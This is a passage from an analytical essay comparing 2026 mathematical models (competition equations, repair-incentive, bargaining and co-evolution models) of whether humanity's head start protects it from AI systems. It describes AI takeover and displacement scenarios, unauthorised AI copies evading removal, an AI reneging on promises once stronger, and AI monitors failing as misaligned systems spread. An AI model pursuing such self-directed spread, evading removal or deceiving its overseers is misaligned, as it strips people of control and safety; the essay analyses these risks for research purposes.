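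The equations also make the harm to newcomers proportional to the number of residents, which fits humans and AI systems badly. One engineer can shut down a building full of copies of an AI system, and a billion people who never go near a server add little to the harm. Some people would help AI systems for money or out of sympathy. So b depends on whether a fairly small number of companies and officials notice a threat, agree about it and act in time. It could be very large one year and below 1 the next without any change in the human population.

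The value of b could also fall because AI systems had more hardware outside people's control. If their capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, a b of 100 would fall to 1 in just under five years, by the same arithmetic as for yearly doubling.

My best guess is that b is now well above 1 for AI systems acting against people's wishes, because they cannot replace their own chips.

Nobody can measure these coefficients for humanity with the invasion experiments that ecologists run on microbes. Part of b might be measurable, for instance by recording how long unauthorised copies last on a network whose owners are trying to remove them, but there is no safe way to measure a. Even a good measurement would soon be out of date, because the hardware more than doubles every year.

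### What if humans and AI systems help each other?

The coefficients a and b are positive when the two sides compete. If AI systems make people more productive, and people respond by building data centres, both coefficients are negative. With a at −0.2 and b at −0.5, for example, people settle at 133% of the carrying capacity they would have alone, and AI systems at 167% of theirs. Neither side can exclude the other in this case, so neither needs protection or gains it by being first.

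The equations do not describe the relationship between humans and AI systems well. If a and b are both −2, each population increases the number of the other that can be supported, and both grow to infinity. The equations also assume that a newcomer left alone would grow to its carrying capacity. If people disappeared tomorrow, AI systems would stop running when the power stations and cooling failed. Their carrying capacity without people is therefore zero, and b has no meaningful value because that number is in its denominator.

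Lo and Zhao cite work on how mutualisms, relationships that benefit both sides, break down when one partner comes to depend less on the other. AI systems would depend less on people if they could make chips, generate power and repair machines without them. Until then, a system that harmed humanity as a whole would damage its own means of survival, though it might still do so.

The two effects can have opposite signs. People might keep building data centres because the owners profit, even as AI systems made life worse for everyone else. Then a, the competitive effect of AI on people, would be positive, and b, the effect of people on AI, would be negative. In the equations, a newcomer that the residents help grows from any starting number, and it replaces them if a is above 1. A head start protects people only if they use it to obstruct AI, and those who could do so have little reason to while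 AI is making them money.

### Is humanity in the Neanderthals' position?

People who compare humanity with the Neanderthals usually imagine a large AI population that grows faster than ours. They point out that the Neanderthals vanished even though modern humans had no common leader, often fought among themselves and took risks whenever they used violence, and even though peaceful trade might have been safer for both. They argue that we therefore cannot rely on such things to save us. In their view, AI systems would not need to plan a single decisive attack, because they might gradually take more of the land and energy that people need.

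This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that losses from violence or divided opponents rule out displacement. It does not show that more capable populations usually displace the less capable ones they meet. The cause of the Neanderthals' extinction is still disputed.

The comparison with Neanderthals also doesn't test founder control. In the cultural model of their extinction, Neanderthals could never have kept a few modern humans out, so we cannot learn from it how a resident with that power would fare. AI systems also still need people, whereas modern humans did not need Neanderthals to make their tools or feed them. If AI systems stopped needing people, the comparison would become closer and more worrying.

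### Would AI systems live somewhere else?

The chemist Ugo Bardi expects humans and AI systems to compete in the way the model assumes. In *The Limits to AIs*, he starts with competition for land, which AI systems would want for solar panels and people need for farms. He reasons from Gause's experiments that AI systems should win because they are more efficient. But the best land for solar panels is desert, which suits people poorly. He estimates that 30–40% of the Earth's ice-free land, including wet forests and the far north, is bad for solar power but decent for people.

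Space is even better for solar power. A panel in orbit at the Earth's distance from the Sun receives 1,360 watts per square metre without interruption, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. Bardi therefore thinks that AI systems will mostly move into orbit, and that a boundary like the treeline on a mountain will separate them from us.

This is a good reason to expect AI systems to prefer other places, but a weaker reason to expect them to leave ours alone. A growing population can use the best sites first and the poorer ones later, and Bardi admits that panels could cover the less sunny land too. He answers that AI systems with limited materials would put panels where they yield the most power. That holds while materials are scarce compared with good sites. His argument also relies on engineers solving problems with waste heat and radiation in space.

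Moving apart would affect a and b differently. People could do little to obstruct AI systems in orbit, so b would fall. AI systems could still return for minerals, as Bardi expects, so a might fall much less. Under founder control, people could then lose the protection of being first, because AI systems would have a refuge in which to multiply. Even after the separation, people would be relying on AI systems to have no further use for the Earth.

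People are also poorer in Bardi's peaceful future. AI systems mine most of the remaining minerals, and a smaller human population lives with less technology, perhaps by farming and recycling the ruins.

### Are AI systems a population at all?

In the model, a population grows or shrinks according to how its members fare, but the number of running copies of an AI system depends on how many a company decides to pay for. When OpenAI's agents had finished their proof, the company got rid of them without having to outcompete them. On this view AI systems are equipment, like lorries, and the question of whether they will displace humanity does not apply.

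Bardi and Lo and Zhao reply that natural selection doesn't require desires. Models vary, companies copy the ones that do well and abandon the rest, and whatever helps a model spread becomes more common. This is a sound argument that AI systems can evolve, but evolving doesn't make them our competitors. Wheat also varies and spreads through human choices. It takes up a great deal of land that people might otherwise use, but they plant it because it feeds them.

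AI systems would be more like a competing species if they could spread when nobody wanted them to. The intrusion at Hugging Face is a small step in that direction, and a system that earned money and rented its own servers would be a larger one. Whether AI systems count as a population is therefore probably a matter of degree, and the answer may differ between systems.

The Scientific American article suggests that AI is likely to become part of things that already exist, such as a company with a human owner and machines running its operations and research. The competitors would then be mixtures of people and AI, so an equation that puts humans on one side and AI systems on the other would describe the wrong contest. Some people would gain from this competition while others lost their livelihoods.

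Humans as a species could still lose such a contest. The article describes two states run by AI, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One focuses on its citizens' pleasure, and the other spends less on its citizens and more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger, might conquer the first, and might eventually decide to do without its own citizens. The article therefore argues that people should keep an economic role.

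## What do mathematical models of humans and AI say about a human head start?

Four models published in 2026 give different results, partly because "head start" means different things in them. In one, a large human population can win a race against AI systems because it can repair more of those systems after failures, so they gain more by helping people. Another doesn't include population sizes, and people in it keep what they had before AI only while they can withhold something AI systems need or seriously damage those systems. In the other two, whether the starting point matters depends on which version of the equations one uses.

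None of the four models uses the Lotka–Volterra equations. Under founder control, an established human population would keep AI systems out by outnumbering them, but this cannot happen in any of the four.

### If AI systems need people to repair them

Lo and Zhao build their model on the risk, mentioned earlier, that a single failure disables many copies of an AI model at once. They divide the AI population into lineages, each a family of systems with the same design, infrastructure and tendencies. Each time step is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year, so a human generation spans 25 to 120 cycles. In each cycle, a failure strikes every AI system at once with probability p.

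In an ordinary cycle, each system either spends all its resources on copying itself or uses a fraction c of those resources to help people. Lo and Zhao call the helpful systems aligned and the others self-directed. After a failure, people restore an aligned system with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. A lineage may also have some ability to restore itself.

The lineage that grows fastest over many cycles eventually outnumbers the rest. Because growth compounds, it has to survive the bad cycles as well as grow in the good ones. If people never restored self-directed systems, and AI systems could not restore themselves, a lineage with no aligned members would vanish at the first failure. A lineage with only aligned members would survive but grow slowly. Long-run growth would be fastest with an aligned share of p/c, where p is the fraction of cycles with a failure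 and c is the fraction of its output a system loses by helping. If failures strike in 5% of cycles and helping reduces a system's output by 10%, half the systems end up aligned, although nobody designed them to be.

People make mistakes, however, and AI systems may learn to repair themselves. With h for the AI systems' own repair capacity divided by the human one, the aligned share becomes

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

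or zero if this is negative. Suppose failures strike in 2% of cycles and helping costs 10%. Then at most 20% of systems are aligned, and none are once AI systems' own repair capacity reaches about a fifth of the human one, however well people judge.

Rewarding aligned systems in ordinary cycles, for example with extra hardware or capital, works better than repairs. If the rewards make up for what systems lose by helping, every system ends up aligned.

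The model has no carrying capacities, so neither population slows its own growth by crowding, and the condition for founder control cannot apply.

### How much alignment do people need?

Some alignment may not be enough. In Lo and Zhao's model the human population grows at the rate

g + E[Bf − H(1 − f)]

where g is its growth rate without AI, B is the benefit from aligned activity and H is the harm from self-directed activity. E measures how exposed people are to AI, and it rises with the number of AI systems per person.

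If exposure can rise without limit, the term in square brackets eventually outweighs g, so people survive only if f is above H/(B + H). At least half of AI activity has to be aligned if aligned activity does as much good as self-directed activity does harm, but a third is enough if it does twice as much good. If exposure has a ceiling, the required share is a little lower, because people's own growth can offset some harm.

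Lo and Zhao consider the case where AI systems could outgrow people without human help. They prove that both populations then grow indefinitely if the aligned share of AI systems is above the required share, and that people die out if it is below. In the example where at most 20% of systems are aligned, people would therefore die out if the required share were a third.

In this version, starting numbers don't change the outcome. The human capacity to repair each AI system is fixed, so starting with ten billion people instead of one billion leads to the same result later.

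To see how hard the requirement is to meet, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of the model's inputs from ranges they chose for illustration, assuming that AI systems could not repair themselves. The aligned share exceeded the required share in only 2.4% of the combinations. Adding a reward in ordinary cycles, worth 20% of a system's output, raised this to 36.4%. These results suggest that occasional repairs are a weak incentive compared with steady rewards, but the percentages are not probabilities of survival, because nobody has measured the inputs.

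### A race that people can win

A head start in numbers matters when the capacity to repair AI systems depends on the number of people. In this version of the model, a growing AI population does not spread repairs more thinly, because one software patch can serve every copy. A larger human population has more repair capacity, which makes AI systems more aligned and helps the human population grow. A shrinking human population has less repair capacity, which can make AI systems less aligned and shrink the population further.

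Lo and Zhao simulated a case in which failures strike in 10% of cycles, helping costs 20% of output, and people judge correctly 98% of the time. The required share is 32%. Putting these numbers into the formula for the aligned share gives:

| Human repair capacity, as a multiple of AI systems' own | Aligned share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 5.8 | 32% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 100 | 47% |

In the model, people are safe once their repair capacity exceeds about 5.8 times that of the AI systems. Above that threshold, the human population grows at every level of exposure, however many AI systems there are. This protection is stronger than founder control, under which a large enough group of newcomers can still displace the resident.

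Below the line, people multiply at first and their repair capacity rises, because AI systems are still scarce and do little harm. But the AI population is growing too, which raises people's exposure to it. If people reach the line before this exposure turns their growth negative, they keep growing. If they don't, their population shrinks towards extinction, and alignment falls with it.

Lo and Zhao ran this race 1,000 times from the same starting state, varying only the timing of the failures. People reached the line within ten human generations in 52% of the runs. In one of these runs, five failures during the first human generation held the AI population back, and people crossed the line in the fourth generation. In a run that people lost, only one failure occurred during the first generation.

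Chance rarely decides a Lotka–Volterra contest between large populations. It decides this race because each failure affects every AI system at once, so having more systems doesn't average out its effect.

The 52% figure applies to one starting state and one set of assumed numbers, so it is almost no use for estimating our own chances. Starting with more people would improve the odds by adding repair capacity and reducing the number of AI systems per person. Winning also means less here than under founder control, because the AI population grows without limit either way and people who win only grow alongside it.

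Another weakness is the assumption that AI systems adjust immediately to the aligned share that suits them best. When Lo and Zhao simulated this adjustment separately, with different numbers, it typically took 12 to 45 human generations, so a race of ten generations or fewer could end before the AI population had adapted. The delay would help people if AI systems started out more aligned than natural selection favours, and hurt people if the systems started out less aligned.

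### When AI systems depend on people completely

If AI systems cannot repair themselves at all, they cannot drive the human population steadily down to zero. As the number of people falls, they repair fewer AI systems, so more failed systems stay broken and the AI population shrinks. Fewer AI systems do less harm, and the human population begins to recover.

Lo and Zhao simulated this with people who judge correctly only 80% of the time. The aligned share is then 20%, below the required 32%, so the human population declines as the AI population grows. The AI population then collapses, the human population recovers, and the AI population starts to grow again. This pattern is more like the population changes of a parasite and its host than those of two competitors.

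In this version, a larger human population doesn't make AI systems better behaved, because the aligned share is the same for any number of people. People are protected because they are the AI systems' only source of repairs.

The protection may be weaker than it sounds. Lo and Zhao prove that human numbers cannot permanently decline towards zero, but they treat numbers as continuous, so a population could fall to a thousandth of a person and still recover. In reality, a few scattered survivors might not be able to rebuild the population, for the same reasons that other species struggle when they are rare. The proof also requires the human capacity to repair AIs to fall to zero as the human population does. If the last few engineers could keep a large AI population running, it would not collapse in time to save the remaining people.

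### When there is too little help to go round

Some human help, such as a replacement chip, can serve only one AI system, unlike a software patch, which can serve any number. Lo and Zhao therefore also consider the case where all AI systems share a fixed amount of human help. As the AI population grows, each system gets less help and therefore less reward for being aligned.

In the paper's example, failures occur in 5% of cycles, helping takes 10% of output, and people judge correctly 98% of the time. Alignment disappears when the AI systems' combined capacity to repair themselves reaches about 49% of the human total. This can happen without any change in AI technology or human judgement.

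The outcome depends on whether the AI population could keep growing without help. If it could not, its numbers cannot rise without limit, and alignment may or may not return. Alignment returned in the run that Lo and Zhao simulated, because failures kept cutting the AI population back, which made each portion of help valuable again. If the AI population could keep growing without help, alignment eventually disappears for good. People then die out if they need any alignment to survive and the AI population can outgrow them unaided. A larger initial human population only delays this, because the total amount of help is fixed.

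AI lineages might also build their own repair capacity, and the switch from helping people to self-repair is then sudden. Both are forms of insurance, and the faster-growing lineages use whichever gives more protection for the same spending. In one example, once self-repair gives more, the favoured lineage still spends about 4.5% of its output on insurance, but none of it on people.

### A critical mass of people who reward the right systems

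So far in the model, people have automatically preferred aligned AI systems. But telling aligned systems from misaligned ones takes effort, and everyone may benefit from the result. Lo and Zhao therefore add two types of people: those who make the effort to target their help at aligned systems, and those who restore AI systems at random. Children inherit their parents' type.

If alignment benefits both types equally, those who target their help carry a burden that the others don't. Their share of the population falls to zero from any starting point, and alignment disappears too.

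If those who target their help keep some of the benefit, the share who do so at the start can decide the outcome. Suppose they always judge correctly, failures strike in 2% of cycles, helpers lose 5% by helping, and AI systems cannot repair themselves. More than 55% of people must then target their help before any AI systems are aligned. If the private benefit makes up for the helpers' loss only once 20% of AI systems are aligned, the critical share is about 71%. The habit spreads to everyone above that share and dies out below it.

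This has the structure of founder control, although the contest is between two kinds of people. The critical share falls to about 62% if exposure to AI doubles, because alignment then matters twice as much to those who benefit from it. The habit of rewarding aligned systems may therefore recover from decline if the AI population grows quickly enough, but if growth is slow, too few people may still have the habit by the time it would benefit them.

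Inheritance is the least convincing part of this. Companies and governments evaluate AI systems, and they can change their policies in far less than a generation. Societies also use taxes to pay for things that benefit everyone, such as food inspection. The threshold is more plausible as a claim that customers or companies may not benefit from rewarding good behaviour until enough others do it too.

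### A head start as leverage

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models humanity and AI as two parties bargaining over one unit of resources, without tracking population numbers. How well off people are depends on their share and on how productively they can use it, which AI improves. If AI makes resources three times as productive for people, they need a third of them to be as well off as they were before AI, when they had everything.

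Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all. Let θ be its independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people's labour, institutions and infrastructure. If it refuses to deal with people, it keeps all the resources but works at only a fraction θ of full productivity. If it gives people a share x of the resources and they cooperate, it works at full productivity on the remaining 1 − x. So it gains from a deal only if 1 − x is more than θ.

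Let m be the share people need to be as well off as before or, if it is larger, the share needed to keep them working. Mohseni's main theorem is that some deal leaves both sides better off exactly when

θ < 1 − m

When m is one third, the AI must be unable to produce more than two-thirds of its output without people. This limit doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, because greater capability raises its output with and without people by the same proportion.

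If bargaining fails, people may also be able to destroy a fraction γ of the AI's full output. The AI will then give up a share of up to 1 − θ + γ to avoid a breakdown. Once the AI is fully independent, people can keep a third of the resources only if they could destroy more than a third of its output.

Damage that would be a serious threat to an AI now may be trivial once its output grows. If people could destroy 40 units of output when the AI can produce 100, γ is 0.4. If the AI's full output grows to 1,000 while the damage stays at 40, γ falls to 0.04. A peace that rests on the threat of damage alone benefits only people, since the AI would do better if they did not exist.

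Both conditions concern whether an acceptable deal exists, but people may still get a worse one. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if talks broke down. For people, that can be less than they had before AI, because they might lose a war or be outbid for land and energy. A hard bargainer need offer them only this, or enough to keep them working. On an illustrative path that Mohseni computes, people fall below their old standard of living once the AI could produce about 34% of its output alone, although a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until about 67%.

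These conditions do not include being first. A head start helps only if people have used it to make AI depend on them or to keep the ability to harm it. In the competition equations, residents do more harm as their numbers grow, but leverage need not grow with numbers, and it may even disappear when many people can do the same job. Mohseni proves that if several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until the group that supplies it gets no more than it would if talks failed.

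The people with leverage are therefore those who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere. In one calculation, 5% of the population controls the AI's supply of computing. That group stays above its old standard of living, without any goodwill from the AI, until the AI could produce 92% of its output alone. The rest of the population needs a good deal of goodwill to do the same even when the AI can produce only half of its output alone. Most of this gap comes from assuming that the rest bargain more weakly and would lose more in a conflict, so the exact numbers matter less than the possibility that one part of humanity can keep its head start while the others lose theirs.

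People might also use their leverage before they lose it. In a two-stage version of the model, they can halt the development of more independent AI after the first stage, and they do if they expect a bad deal later, even when continuing on better terms would benefit both sides. The AI could promise those terms to avoid the halt, but once it is stronger it has no reason to keep the promise unless something binds it. Any binding arrangement is therefore most valuable to people while they can still halt development.

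### Will AI keep needing people?

The theorem does not determine how fast AI becomes independent. Mohseni assumes that independence rises with capability, and that people's power to do damage does not keep up. Several writers whose views Mohseni collects expect people to remain useful or secure for much longer.

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. He reasons that the supply of AI is limited, so it makes sense to use it where its advantage is largest and leave the remaining work to people. But he allows that if energy can be turned into more computing, it might be profitable to starve people to make more AI. Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something to production. People keep their old standard of living only if what they add is worth more than the resources they need.

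Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks people have a lasting advantage because they care about other people. This would preserve some human jobs as long as the customers are human, but it gives people no leverage over an AI that wants nothing from them. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson values AI that complements human labour because it leaves workers with bargaining power, which is close to what the theorem implies. The disagreement is over whether that kind of AI will last.

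Growth is a better reply to Mohseni. If resources became 30 times as productive in human hands, people would need only a thirtieth of them to be as well off as before. If that share were also enough to keep people working, a deal that left them as well off as before would be possible until the AI could produce almost 97% of its output alone. An AI that needed people for a few difficult tasks might then keep them in comfort. But an AI that was fully independent and indifferent to people would still lose something by leaving them even a thirtieth of the resources.

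Another objection, made by Matthew Barnett, is that an AI that doesn't need people may have no reason to harm them either. Mohseni accepts this if the AI can get what it wants without affecting what people have. People would then lose nothing if bargaining failed, so they would need no leverage. The model's pessimistic conclusion therefore holds only if people and AI want the same things, which is also a condition for competition in the Lotka–Volterra sense.

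Property law could give humans a different kind of head start. The economist Robin Hanson suggests that people could live on the income from what they already own, provided that all sides accept the same legal system. Owning everything first would then be valuable in itself. Mohseni asks in response who would enforce the law once people could not. If another AI enforces it, people depend on that AI's goodwill, and if AI obeys the law because it was designed to, that is a form of alignment. Property rights might still hold, but ownership cannot be counted as a separate source of safety until someone explains why a stronger party would respect it.

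Mohseni concludes that people who have lost their leverage keep their old standard of living only if the AI cares about them. The care required approaches the maximum if more resources are always worth more to a more capable AI, but it is lower if the AI's other goals can be satisfied.

### Maps of starting conditions

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, describes people and AI systems that benefit each other under some form of governance. Every person and AI system has scores for physical viability, trust and social legitimacy, and each AI system has a further score for its own development. With all the scores in one list x, they change according to

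dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³

Here b is outside support (unrelated to the b of the competition equations). The cubic term, with strength ν, stops the scores growing forever. The matrix A contains every effect proportional to the scores. Self-limitation, governance and conflict add to it, and mutual benefit subtracts from it.

Chakraborty proves that if mutual benefit is weak enough compared with the other three, the system has exactly one equilibrium and converges to it from any starting point. In that case, a head start has no lasting effect.

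Conflict helps to produce a single outcome in these equations, whereas under founder control it produces two. The difference comes from a technical assumption that the conflict matrix is positive semidefinite. With one score for people and one for AI, this means that the square of the harm between them cannot exceed the product of the harms that each does to itself. Founder control requires the harm between the two sides to be stronger than the harm each does to itself, so the assumption rules it out, and only mutual benefit can create a second outcome.

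Chakraborty's simulations track average human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. They started from every combination of 35 levels of AI development and 35 levels of governance. Of these starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7.0% to a state in which both sides were stuck with little benefit. The initial level of AI development affected the outcome most. If it was low or moderate, coexistence usually followed at almost any initial level of governance, whereas a highly developed AI tended to dominate.

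A human head start does matter in the simulations, in the sense that governance has time to grow while AI is still undeveloped. The simulations and the theorem can both be right if the simulations fall outside the theorem's condition, where Chakraborty expects several resting points. But the paper describes the simulations in words without giving their equations, so readers cannot check which assumption makes the starting point matter.

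The percentages also depend on where the grid stops. Extending it to more developed AI would presumably increase the share of starting points that end in domination. The similarity between 52.5% and Lo and Zhao's 52% is a coincidence, since 52.5% is a share of starting points and their 52% is a share of random runs from a single starting point.

### When aligned AI systems are the residents

People might rely on already aligned AI systems to keep out unaligned ones. The aligned systems would then have the head start over the unaligned ones.

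Mohseni models AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share of its resources to people, while a misaligned one keeps everything unless monitors catch it and confiscate part. A few misaligned AIs can spread if their expected loss from monitoring is smaller than the share aligned AIs give away.

If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, they become less reliable as misaligned systems multiply, which creates a tipping point. Suppose aligned systems leave a third of their resources to people, and monitors in a fully aligned population catch 80% of misaligned systems and confiscate three-quarters of those systems' resources. Misaligned systems then die out if they start below about 44% of the population and take over if they start above it. If the monitors catch only 50%, the tipping point falls to about 11%. Being established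 protects the aligned systems, much as it protects a resident species under founder control.

That protection looks weaker if aligned systems produce misaligned ones by accident. In August 2026 the research group EleutherAI published a model of the AI labour used to build more AI. It divides this labour into a pool that cooperates with human oversight and a pool that does not. Each pool tends to produce successors like itself, but cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative labour by mistake, at a rate of 6.2% in the central estimate. Developers and cooperative systems detect and fix part of the uncooperative labour.

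On the central path, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles near 25%. At that point, out of every 100 units of AI labour, the 75 cooperative units accidentally produce about 4.7 uncooperative ones, and the 25 uncooperative units reproduce themselves. Fixes deal with about 19% of these 29.7 uncooperative units, which leaves about 24. Some fixes destroy the work they catch, so total output falls to about 96 units and the uncooperative share stays at about 25%.

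EleutherAI found that, on this path, changing the starting share of uncooperative labour or how well human developers perform does not change the long-run result. Even a pool that began with no uncooperative labour would eventually become 25% uncooperative, because mistakes keep adding more. Human labour begins at five times the amount of AI labour but stays constant, so the ratio of human to AI labour halves each time AI labour doubles. Humanity's head start in doing the work therefore delays the long-run result but does not change it.

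The rates matter far more. The uncooperative share would stay below 10% if cooperative AI systems made mistakes half as often, or if uncooperative labour were about 30% less effective at reproducing itself. But the long-run solution of the equations shows that a small rise in the rate of mistakes, from 6.2% to about 8%, would eliminate the plateau, and the uncooperative share would climb to 100% from any start. The rate at which newcomers trickled into a full territory had a similar limit.

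With the central numbers, the same equations have a second stable outcome, in which all AI labour is uncooperative. Once human labour is negligible, the model reaches this outcome only if the uncooperative share starts above about 93%. Today's starting point is deep inside the other outcome's basin of attraction. The exact boundary means little, because EleutherAI does not trust the model when uncooperative labour is common. By then the two pools might be attacking each other, which the equations don't include.
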